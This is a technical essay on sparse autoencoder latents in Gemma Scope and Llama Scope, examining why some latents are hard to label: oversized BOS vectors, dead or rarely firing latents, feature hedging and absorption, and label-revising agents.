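Zhengfu He and colleagues left the start and end tokens out of Llama Scope's training, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope. For the SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues also excluded the prefix that opens the user's turn. They give two reasons: its tokens have much larger vectors than other tokens, and they are the same in every document. Both reasons also apply to the start token (BOS).

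Large vectors have a disproportionate influence on the squared error. For the first Gemma 2B, Kissane and colleagues counted a vector as oversized if its length was above 300, when the average was about 45. A vector at this cutoff has about 44 times the squared length of an average one, so failing to reconstruct it would add as much to the SAE's loss as failing on 44 ordinary tokens.

Because of this exclusion, nothing in training limits how many latents fire on BOS. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, the forum user ShayanShamsi ran a 16K-wide Gemma Scope SAE from layer 20 on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and counted the latents with a value above 1. The first token had 5,245, nearly a third of the dictionary, while the other tokens had between 56 and 155. ShayanShamsi doesn't name the first token, but it was almost certainly BOS.

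A member of Google's team replied that activations in chat models are generally larger, so more latents fire. That explains why the other tokens exceeded the SAE's average L0 of 68, but not why the first token had so many more. Its sheer size probably does. Suppose that the product of a latent's encoder direction and an ordinary vector is 0.3, that its bias is −1 and that its threshold is 2. The latent's value is −0.7, so it doesn't fire. If the vector becomes 20 times as long, the value becomes

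$$20 \times 0.3 - 1 = 5$$

and the latent fires, although the direction of the vector has not changed. This can happen to any latent whose encoder direction points even slightly towards the BOS vector.

One such token can distort an average. In a prompt of 128 tokens, 127 ordinary tokens with 68 active latents each and one BOS token with 5,245 would give an average L0 of

$$\frac{127 \times 68 + 5245}{128} \approx 108$$

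Lieberum and colleagues avoid this by leaving special tokens out of their evaluations, and Google DeepMind does the same for Gemma Scope 2, so the published L0 and error figures don't cover these tokens. Google DeepMind largely kept the first suite's training method, so the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs may have the same gap.

In every chat, the gap covers several tokens at the start. A researcher looking for latents that distinguish the user's turn from the model's could easily pick ones that fire only because the prefix has oversized vectors.

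SAEs can learn to represent such tokens. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B on 5 million tokens from the chat version, without filtering out the oversized vectors. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

### Labels based on the first token

Labelling and evaluation don't always treat the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token the same way. Several labels on Neuronpedia show that the labelling model received BOS among its examples. One, for latent 15911 in a 16K-wide SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, describes the presence of the BOS marker.

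In a 65K-wide SAE at the same layer, Neuronpedia's label for latent 56291 begins with "instances of the word 'bos' and variations" and goes on to mention structured data. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the label, apparently mistook the marker's name for a word in the text. Someone searching for latents about structured data could find this one and be misled.

A label can be misleading even if the marker is read correctly. Training never included BOS, so the latent's direction comes entirely from ordinary text. But the oversized BOS vector can produce very high latent values, so BOS is likely to fill the list of strongest firings and crowd out the text on which the latent learned to fire.

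A latent's density gives a rough check on whether it fires on BOS. BOS at the start of a prompt attends only to itself, so its vector is the same in every prompt, and a latent fires on it either always or never. If prompts are 128 tokens long and the count includes BOS, a latent that fires on it must have a density of at least 1/128, or 0.78%.

Neuronpedia labels latent 3358, at layer 1 of Gemma 2 9B, as a BOS latent and lists its density as 0.857%, or about 26,960 firings in a sample of 24,576 prompts. If one firing per prompt is on BOS, about 2,400 are on other tokens. The label doesn't mention these firings, although the SAE was trained only on tokens other than BOS.

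Latent 10545 at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B also has a label for BOS, but Neuronpedia lists a density of only 0.206%. That is about 9,700 firings in 36,864 prompts, too few for the latent to fire in every prompt. Either the count leaves out BOS at the start of prompts, or the latent doesn't fire there and the label is wrong or incomplete.

Nobody appears to have counted how many labels BOS has affected. The count would take little compute because the BOS vector is the same in every text. A researcher could run the model once on BOS alone, list the latents that fire in each SAE, and relabel them using samples without special tokens.

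### Reconstruction error by position

The tokens just after BOS are the ones that the SAEs reconstruct best. Lieberum and colleagues measured the error at each position for 131K-wide SAEs from the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving out special tokens. The error was close to zero at the start of the text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on the part of the model:

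| SAE trained on | Error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks at about the tenth token, then falls slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Other models, layers and widths showed similar curves. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short sequences of tokens. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation, the model's predictions seemed to worsen slightly less for the first few tokens than for later ones, but their measurements were noisy.

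Repetition may also contribute to the low error at the start. The vector for the first word after BOS depends only on that word and BOS, so it is identical in every text that starts with the same word. These SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 7.8 million texts of 1,024 tokens. If 2% of the texts began with "The", the training data would have included the same vector about 156,000 times. Later in a text, the vector for "The" depends on everything before it and almost never repeats exactly.

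If this explanation is right, some latents may be specific to common openings and fire on "The" only at the start of a text. A labelling model without offsets would label such a latent "the word 'The'", which would be wrong for nearly all later uses of "The" in the text.

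## Which latents fire too rarely to be labelled?

A labelling model needs examples of a latent firing, and for some latents there are few or none. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that up to 29% of the latents in some Gemma 2 SAEs were dead. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues regarded about 10% inactive latents as satisfactory. Both figures count latents that did not fire in a limited sample of text, so some may fire on other text. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the widest Gemma Scope SAEs.

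### How much text is enough?

A dead latent never fires on any text, whereas a near-dead one may represent a rare but real concept, such as one particular village, or fire on a few unrelated tokens. A researcher can't tell these cases apart if the latent never fires in the sample.

Suppose that a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens and that its firings are independent. The chance that a sample of $N$ tokens contains none of them is:

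$$P(\text{no firing}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of missing a latent that fires once per million tokens ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$). Collecting 20 firings of this latent, as many as GPT-4o had for each Llama Scope label, would take about 20 million tokens on average. A sample of that size has a 53% chance of containing at least 20 firings, and raising the chance to 90% takes about 26 million tokens.

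The samples used vary widely in size. Llama Scope used 100,000 tokens as its criterion for inactive latents. Neuronpedia uses 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens for a residual-stream SAE on Gemma 2 2B, but 24,576 for an MLP SAE on the same model and for a residual-stream SAE on Gemma 2 9B. For their frequency charts, Gemma Scope used 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and Gemma Scope 2 used 50,000.

| Sample | Tokens | Chance of missing a latent that fires once per million tokens | Rarest latent with 20 expected firings |
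|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, inactive latents | 100,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 tokens |
| Neuronpedia, smaller sample | 3.1 million | 4% | 1 in 157,000 |
| Neuronpedia, larger sample | 4.7 million | 0.9% | 1 in 236,000 |
| Gemma Scope, frequency charts | 20.5 million | Almost zero | 1 in 1.0 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, frequency charts | 51.2 million | Almost zero | 1 in 2.6 million |

An SAE could have 10% inactive latents by the Llama Scope criterion even if none were dead. If 11% of its latents fired once per million tokens and the rest fired often, the expected share of silent latents would be 0.11 × 0.90 ≈ 0.10.

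If a latent never fires in a sample, that sets an upper limit on how often it fires, though no finite sample can bring the limit to zero. A latent with a density of $3/N$ fires at least once in 95% of samples of $N$ tokens. A latent that is silent in 100,000 tokens therefore probably fires less than once in 33,000 tokens. The limit is once in 1.6 million tokens for Neuronpedia's larger sample and once in 6.8 million for Gemma Scope's frequency charts.

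These calculations are optimistic because firings are rarely independent. A latent for a particular village will probably fire several times in an article about the village and then not fire again for millions of tokens. If a latent averages one firing per million tokens but fires in bursts of ten, it has only one burst per 10 million tokens. The chance that Neuronpedia's larger sample misses it then rises from 0.9% to 62%. Even 20 firings would come from only about two texts, and a labelling model could easily base its label on something in those texts other than the latent's concept.

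How often a latent fires also depends on the kind of text. Neuronpedia draws its prompts from the Pile, a public collection of texts, while Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on text like the training data of the first Gemma models. A latent for a subject common in one collection may look dead in the other.

Training used far more text than any of these samples. The 16K-wide Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens would have fired about 4,000 times, or once every 244 training batches. The examples needed for a label therefore existed during training. If Google DeepMind had saved this latent's strongest firings from the last billion tokens, it would have had about 1,000 examples to choose from.

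### Dead and near-dead shares by width

Lieberum and colleagues chart how often latents fire at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but they don't state how many are dead. The chart covers six widths from 16K to 524K, all with the same sparsity penalty. As the SAEs get wider, most of the distribution moves towards lower frequencies. The 1M-wide SAEs are not part of this series, because Google DeepMind trained them with a different range of penalties.

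Paulo and colleagues found that about 10% of latents at a width of 16K, and about 30% at 131K, fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. These are still the most useful numbers, but they are upper limits on the near-dead share, because 200 firings are plenty for a label. A latent at this cutoff would fire about 94 times in the larger of Neuronpedia's samples.

Google DeepMind's charts for Gemma Scope 2 show that most latents fire rarely, but the team again doesn't report what share are dead. Rarer latents in this suite tended to have slightly better labels, so a shortage of examples may be the main obstacle to labelling many near-dead latents. However, this trend is weak evidence about latents that fired too rarely to be scored.

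The same caution applies to comparisons between widths. *SAEBench* (2025) found that interpretability scores for Gemma Scope SAEs rose steadily from 16K to 1M latents, but its labelling test leaves out the rarest latents. In the settings on Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the threshold for a dead latent is 15 firings in 2 million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens on average would fire about twice in that sample, so it would almost certainly count as dead.

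### Why wider SAEs have rarer latents

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The average density of a latent is the SAE's L0 divided by its number of latents $M$:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{L0}{M}$$

If the L0 stays at 50, every doubling of the width halves the average density:

| Latents | Average density | Average firings in Neuronpedia's larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 in 328 tokens | 14,400 |
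| 131,072 | 1 in 2,621 tokens | 1,800 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 in 20,972 tokens | 225 |

A typical latent in a 1M-wide SAE fires less often than the seemingly sufficient average of 225 times, because dense latents and other frequent ones account for a large part of that average. Gemma Scope 2 also has 262K-wide SAEs with an L0 of only 10 on every layer. Their latents fire on average once every 26,000 tokens or so, close to the rate for a 1M-wide SAE with an L0 of 50.

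Some of a wider SAE's extra latents may represent rare concepts that a narrower SAE had no room for. Others come from feature splitting. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty may also encourage wide SAEs to learn frequent combinations of concepts instead of new ones. If "red" and "triangle" each occur independently on 1% of tokens, a latent for "red triangle" would fire on only 0.01%. The SAE would then need one latent on those tokens instead of two.

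Widening an SAE may also add many latents that never fire. *ELROND* (2026) gives an extreme example from an image-generating model. With the same 50,000 training examples and the same K, widening the SAE from 2,048 to 65,536 latents reduced the share that ever fired from 73% to 14%. The number that fired still rose from 1,497 to 9,228, so a high share of dead latents doesn't mean the extra width was useless. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on far more data, so these percentages don't apply to them.

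### Why latents die, and how training can revive them

Anthropic ran into both problems early. Its 2023 SAE for a one-layer language model had a separate cluster of latents that fired far less often than the others. Anthropic suspected that these came from SAE training and did not reflect anything in the model. In 2024, it trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE still had by far the most live latents, about 12 million. Some of the latents counted as dead may have been rare, since a latent that fires on average once per 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

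A latent that never fires during training is stuck, because its encoder direction gets no gradient. Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- Resampling gives dead latents new starting weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs poorly.
- Ghost gradients run an extra reconstruction through the dead latents so that they receive a training signal.
- An auxiliary loss called AuxK trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave behind.

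Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in their SAE with 16 million latents by using AuxK and starting the encoder directions equal to the decoder directions. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), AuxK lowered the share from 29.4% to 0.4% in an SAE with 9,216 latents and a K of 64, trained on text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole text). Raising K to 256 without AuxK lowered the share to 4.1% but made the SAE less sparse.

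Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the reason that latents die in the first place. They found that many are dead before training begins. At that point the biases are zero, so the value of a latent with encoder direction $w$ is:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the text. If the first term is −10 and the second never exceeds 4, the latent can't fire. Simon and colleagues measure the size of the average relative to the variation around it by the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$. For a sample of 100,000 activations, they estimate the share of latents whose value is always negative as:

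$$P(\text{always negative}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate is 0.001% for $\gamma = 1$, 20% for $\gamma = 5$ and 39% for $\gamma = 15$. TopK stops more latents from firing when $\gamma$ is high, because the latents that align best with the average take nearly all of the K places. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that were always negative and 0.89 with the share that never took a place.

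Starting the SAE's bias at the centre of the activations fixes this by removing the constant term. In a layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. AuxK helps less here because it gives no gradient to latents with negative values. Centring also made the SAE more useful. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one four times as wide captured 73. Better training could therefore have put many of the dead latents to use.

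Dead latents were easier to avoid in language models. Simon and colleagues could train an SAE without any for every language model they tested, but they used only one middle layer per model. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that the dead latents in Llama Scope were concentrated in the SAEs trained on the attention outputs of all layers and the MLP outputs of the last two. Activations there vary mainly along relatively few directions, which leaves less for other latents to represent. The paper reduces the number of dead latents by initializing the latents within those directions.

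Neither Llama Scope nor the first Gemma Scope used a loss term to revive latents. Google DeepMind started the decoder bias at zero in both Gemma Scope suites, so Simon and colleagues' mechanism could affect layers with a high $\gamma$. Identical starting directions for the encoder and decoder probably helped keep latents active, as did a sparsity penalty that rose gradually, over 10,000 steps in the first suite and 50,000 in the second. The gradual rise gave latents time to become useful before the full penalty applied.

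### Finding text for latents that seem dead

Users of a finished suite can't change its training, but they can look for text that makes a silent latent fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with two methods that start from the latent's effect on the model's output and need no examples of the latent firing.

The first method, VocabProj, ranks tokens much as Sun and colleagues did to find alphabet latents, but first applies the model's final normalisation to the decoder direction. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. TokenChange instead sets the latent to a high value while running the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, and records which tokens' logits change most on average. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from these tokens.

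The computation needed for VocabProj and TokenChange doesn't depend on how rarely a latent fires. For all the MLP neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that VocabProj takes about 140 times less computation than collecting examples from a sample like Neuronpedia's, and TokenChange about 390 times less. The difference is even larger for a near-dead latent, because collecting examples would require a much bigger sample.

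Before examining dead latents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels on 4,160 latents from Gemma Scope and 2,560 from Llama Scope, along with units from two other models. In their input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a label and wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The label passed if the latent's peak activation, averaged across sentences, was higher for the first five than for the other five. In the output test, the model containing the latent wrote three sets of texts, each with a different latent amplified, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

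For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Labels based on the promoted tokens from both methods passed the input test 53% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less than labels from activating texts. Promoted tokens did much worse for MLP latents in Llama Scope, where VocabProj labels passed the input test 20% of the time and TokenChange labels 25%, compared with 56% for labels from activating texts. So the tokens a latent promotes are sometimes a good guide to when it fires, but not in every suite.

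Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents, all dead according to Neuronpedia, from the residual-stream and MLP SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. For each one, Gemini wrote 150 sentences based on the VocabProj and TokenChange labels. The researchers also built 1,450 sequences by randomly combining the tokens that the two methods found. They counted a latent as revived if any of these prompts made it fire.

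The prompts activated 491 residual-stream latents (62%) and 85 MLP latents (9.1%). These percentages imply about 1,726 latents were tested, so roughly a third fired at least once. One of them, latent 64628 at layer 23, had the VocabProj label "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". It fired on a line about player agency and branching narratives, and turning it up made the model write about games. Its label was usable even though Neuronpedia's sample contained no example of it firing.

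It is less clear how many of the other revived latents represent a real concept. Only 70 of them fired on one of Gemini's sentences. For 423 of them (73%), the successful prompt was the BOS token followed by one other token. Neuronpedia's larger sample has 36,864 prompts, so at most that many of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary can start a prompt. Some of these latents may fire on an unusual token at the start of a text and almost nowhere else.

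BOS may also have caused some of the firings, since its unusually large vector can activate thousands of unrelated latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't mention excluding firings on BOS. If they counted them and Neuronpedia did not, a latent that fires only on BOS would look dead there and revived in the experiment. This could help explain why many more latents revived in the residual stream than in the MLPs, where Gemma Scope's SAEs read normalised outputs.

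The experiment also lacked a control with prompts built from random tokens or from another latent's label. Random strings of tokens produce unusual activations, which might make a silent latent fire even if its label is wrong. If prompts built from a latent's own label were much better at making it fire than prompts built from another latent's label, the label would have predicted something real about the latent.

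The silent latents may not be dead, because the 1,600 prompts may not have included text that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only what tokens can express, so latents for position are hard to describe. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, because later layers still transform what a latent writes. A label for a silent latent's effect needs particular care, because turning up any latent adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, and even a dead latent can then produce text with a clear theme. Such a label would describe the effect of adding that direction, although the latent never fires in normal use.

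## Why do some latents fit no single description?

Diffuse latents fire at ordinary rates, but no single description fits the texts they fire on. Some have a pattern that the labelling model missed, and others seem to mix several concepts because of how SAE training works. Giving the labelling model better examples probably lowers the share of latents that fail a fuzzing test from about 28% to 18%. The share that fail a detection test falls only from about 32% to 28%. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the remaining failures come from each cause.

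### A test for diffuse latents

A latent is diffuse if its label fits the strongest firings but fails on weaker ones, or if no label beats chance at any firing strength. It must also fire often enough to test but on no more than 10% of tokens, which rules out near-dead and dense latents.

Take an imaginary latent with the label "legal disputes". The label fits 18 of the 20 passages on which the latent fires most strongly, so it looks accurate. A fairer sample has 100 passages, ten from each of ten bands of firing strength, and the label fits only 30 of them:

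| Passages | Label fits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest band | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Second and third bands | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Fourth and fifth bands | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Weakest five bands | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Latent silent | 5 of 100 | 5% |

If the scoring model judges every passage correctly, the label's detection score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{30}{100} + \frac{95}{100}\right) \approx 0.63$$

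This score is above the lenient pass mark of 0.60, although the label is almost useless for the weaker half of the firings. The score would be about 0.93 if only the 20 strongest passages were used. A single score can therefore hide a diffuse latent that separate results for each band would reveal.

The other 70 passages can help identify the cause. If most of them are about sports injuries, the latent needs a second label. If they are about all kinds of arguments, it needs a broader one. If they have nothing in common, the problem may be with the latent itself.

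Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of this decline in Gemma 2 9B, even for labels based on the whole range of firing strengths. Some decline is therefore normal, and the cutoff for calling a latent diffuse is a matter of choice. Weak firings add less to the SAE's output, so a label that covers only the strong ones can still be useful.

### Writing several labels for one latent

A latent that responds to a few clear concepts could have a usable list of labels instead of a single label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Gemma Scope latents and on neurons from other models. For each unit, the method takes 1,000 texts from the 1% with the highest average activation and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each cluster.

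To score a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the share of pairs in which one of these texts activates the unit more than a random control text does.

| | Best of five labels | Average of the five | Single label from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, random labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | – |
| Gemma Scope latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

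Using several labels per neuron improved scores for GPT-2 XL. Part of that gain comes from picking the best of five, since even random labels reach 0.65 that way, but the real labels scored much higher. For Gemma Scope, the best of five labels scored no better than a single label from the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. That sample had only 60 latents, and the confidence intervals for both scores include 0.5.

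The scoring method may also put SAE latents at a disadvantage. As printed, the formula counts a tie as a failure, and ties are common for latents that don't fire on most texts. If a latent has an independent 0.1% chance of firing on each token, it fires in about 40% of 512-token texts. With a random label, it would fire in neither text of a pair 36% of the time, so the score would be 0.32 instead of 0.5. If the code follows the formula, an average of 0.43 could be better than chance.

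A separate result suggests that most Gemma Scope latents don't need several labels for their strongest firings. Kopf and colleagues compared the five labels for each unit and found that Gemma Scope latents had the most similar labels of all the types they tested. Weaker firings may still involve other concepts, but they examined those only for GPT-2 XL. There, labels based on the weakest quarter of activations had a best-of-five score of 0.69, about the same as labels for clusters of random sentences.

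The subject of some dense latents, called context-binding latents, seems to change from text to text, and no fixed number of labels would be enough to describe a latent that does this.

### SAEs that mix correlated concepts

An SAE may also create mixed latents even when the model represents the concepts separately. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this happens when an SAE has too few latents and the concepts are correlated. They call this hedging.

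One of their examples has two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1. A occurs alone on 30% of tokens, A and B occur together on 10%, and B never occurs alone. The SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along A, it reconstructs A perfectly and misses B completely, so the average squared error is 0.10. If it points along (0.957, 0.290), which is mostly A with some B, the error is

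$$0.30 \times 0.084 + 0.10 \times 0.445 \approx 0.070$$

Mixing two concepts in one latent lowers the error by 30%. The mixed latent fires on the same tokens as the unmixed one, so a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the mixing. When the two concepts rarely occur together, the latent instead includes a negative amount of the second one.

Hedging could produce the pattern in the "legal disputes" example. If B sometimes occurs without A, the mixed latent has a value of 0.29 on B alone and 0.96 on A alone. Unless the latent's threshold removes the weaker value, its strongest firings will be on A and some of its weaker ones on B. A strong sparsity penalty can prevent this mixing, because the firings on B alone raise L0.

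To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to an existing SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new latents' concepts, the extra training should remove those parts. They measured how far the old decoder directions shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents, but still present at 65,536, the largest width tested.

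Gemma Scope's SAEs have at least 16,384 latents, so they should have less hedging than the narrow SAEs in this experiment. Hedging doesn't always make a latent hard to describe. When the researchers added one latent, it came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets. Both latents have clear labels, even though the old one's direction had contained part of the new one's concept. Nobody appears to have tested whether latents with more hedging have worse labels.

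Gemma Scope 2 may be more prone to hedging than you would expect from its widths, because each of the smaller groups in its Matryoshka loss behaves like a narrow SAE.

### The wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed in an experiment with 50 artificial features that a low L0 can cause similar mixing even in a wide SAE. Too high an L0 did less damage, and the SAE still learned many latents correctly. Negative mixing may be the hardest kind to describe. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together.

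To find a good L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They tested how well a few latents together could identify concepts in more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. Below that L0, the decoder directions also became more similar, as they would if many latents contained the same concepts.

Both suites often use an L0 much lower than 200. The Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs that Paulo and colleagues tested have an L0 between 30 and 69, and those in Llama Scope have an L0 of 50. If 200 is the right L0, mixing could affect most of their latents.

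However, 200 is only a rough guide. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity between decoder directions barely changed over a wide range of L0, so this measure could rule out very low values but not identify the best one. There may also be no single best value, because in an SAE with an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely.

### More specific latents that take over some cases

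In an SAE, a more specific latent can also fire in place of a general one on some tokens. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", where latent 1085 fires instead.

Latent 1085 also encodes that the word begins with S. Its decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount. Removing latent 1085 on the token "short" reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other latent. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of latent 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

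The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. The word "short" always begins with S, so a latent for "short" can also encode the first letter, and the SAE then needs only one active latent on that token instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the width or L0 did not eliminate it. Widening an SAE reduces hedging but makes absorption worse, so no width avoids both.

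Absorption alone probably explains few diffuse latents. The tokens on which latent 6510 still fires all fit the label "words that begin with S". The label fails only on tokens such as "short", where the latent should fire but doesn't. A test that uses random passages where the latent doesn't fire would rarely include "short", so a label like this can score well and still be unreliable. However, a labelling model might miss the pattern if the words on which a latent still fires are rare and have unrelated meanings.

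The same study gives a reason to doubt that a higher L0 would mean fewer diffuse latents. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues measured how well the best-matching latent identified words that begin with it. The most accurate Gemma Scope SAEs had an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. At a higher L0, the latents fired on more of the words that begin with their letter but also on more words that don't, which is how a diffuse latent behaves. The best L0 may therefore depend on whether researchers read latents one at a time or use several together, as in the tests where an L0 of 200 did best.

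### Latents with a clearer effect than cause

Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring to test labels for what a latent does. For example, one latent makes Gemma 2 9B write about reputation.

For each latent, they cut passages off at the first token on which it fires. Gemma then continues each passage for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent turned up. A labelling model sees which next tokens became more likely on ten of the passages and writes a label $z$. On 30 others, a scoring model reads the continuations and estimates how likely the label is as a description of what the text has more of than usual. The score is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability:

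$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

For example, if steering raises the probability of the label "reputation" from 0.1% to 1%, the score is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Steering strength has to be the same for every latent in a comparison. Otherwise, strong enough steering could make the model repeat one word, which would be easy to label regardless of what the latent does in normal use.

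At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, labels for the effects of real latents scored higher than shuffled labels and labels for random directions. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents with poor labels for their firings had effects that were at least as easy to describe as those of other latents. Diffuse latents at this layer are therefore probably at least as likely as others to have a clear effect. Paulo and colleagues did not set a pass mark or count the latents with a usable label for their effect.

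This approach is less promising in the early layers, where intervention scores were low for all latents. Scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output. At layer 41, the last one, intervention scores had little correlation with fuzzing scores, and it is unclear why.

### Labels that miss a real pattern

Sometimes the latent has a clear pattern and the label is wrong. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires on the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". A text about trouser belts would fit that label but probably wouldn't activate the latent.

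FADE uses four measures to separate such cases from other failures:

- Clarity is high if texts written from the label activate the latent more than random texts do.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that contain the concept activate the latent more than those that don't.
- Purity is high if the texts with strong activations nearly all contain the concept.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the latent's value makes the model write about the concept.

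The "belt" label has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity, which suggests the label is close to the right pattern but imprecise. Low purity suggests the label is too broad or that the latent responds to several things.

Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with new ones for 1,000 random latents at layer 20 of Gemma Scope. Both sets of labels came from texts that strongly activate the latents, but the new ones were made with a better prompt and some changes to how the texts were prepared.

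| | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K latents, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16K latents, new labels | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 65K latents, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 65K latents, new labels | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that a text written from the label activates the latent more than a random text does. The increase in clarity from 0.43 to 0.57 means $P$ rose from about 0.72 to 0.79. Many labels on Neuronpedia could be better. The gain may be smaller by other measures, because the researchers used FADE to improve their prompt. They report only averages, so we don't know how many latents went from an unusable label to a usable one.

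Further changes helped less. Raising the number of example texts from 5 to 50 increased clarity from 0.56 to 0.60, and replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o increased it from 0.58 to 0.61. Much stronger models are now available and may find patterns that these two missed.

The wider SAE's lower scores count against the idea that narrow SAEs cause most diffuse latents. Hedging should be weaker at 65K than at 16K, but the 65K labels were worse. Puri and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes an exact label harder to write. However, wider SAEs scored better in tests by Paulo and colleagues, so the effect of width seems to depend on the layers, models or measures.

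### Agents that test and revise labels

An agent can run experiments to choose between labels. For the imaginary "legal disputes" latent, it could write a passage about neighbours who quarrel but never go to court. If the latent fires, "arguments" is the better label.

*SAGE* (2025), an agent system, follows this approach. One language model writes several labels for a latent based on texts that strongly activate it, and another writes new texts to test them. A third examines how strongly the latent fires on these new texts, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each label.

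*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested a similar system on SAEs for Gemma 2 models. The agent starts with an ordinary label and revises it up to four times. For each version, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not. It then ranks the versions by seven measures.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent's language model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The ranking compared four revisions with one original, so a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good and their ranks were random. If the four revisions were almost identical, the figure would be closer to 50%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a clear improvement to none. The ranking is also relative, so a label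 can rank first and still be poor.

One latent was originally labeled "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but all four revised labels mentioned informal French, which turned out to be its main trigger.

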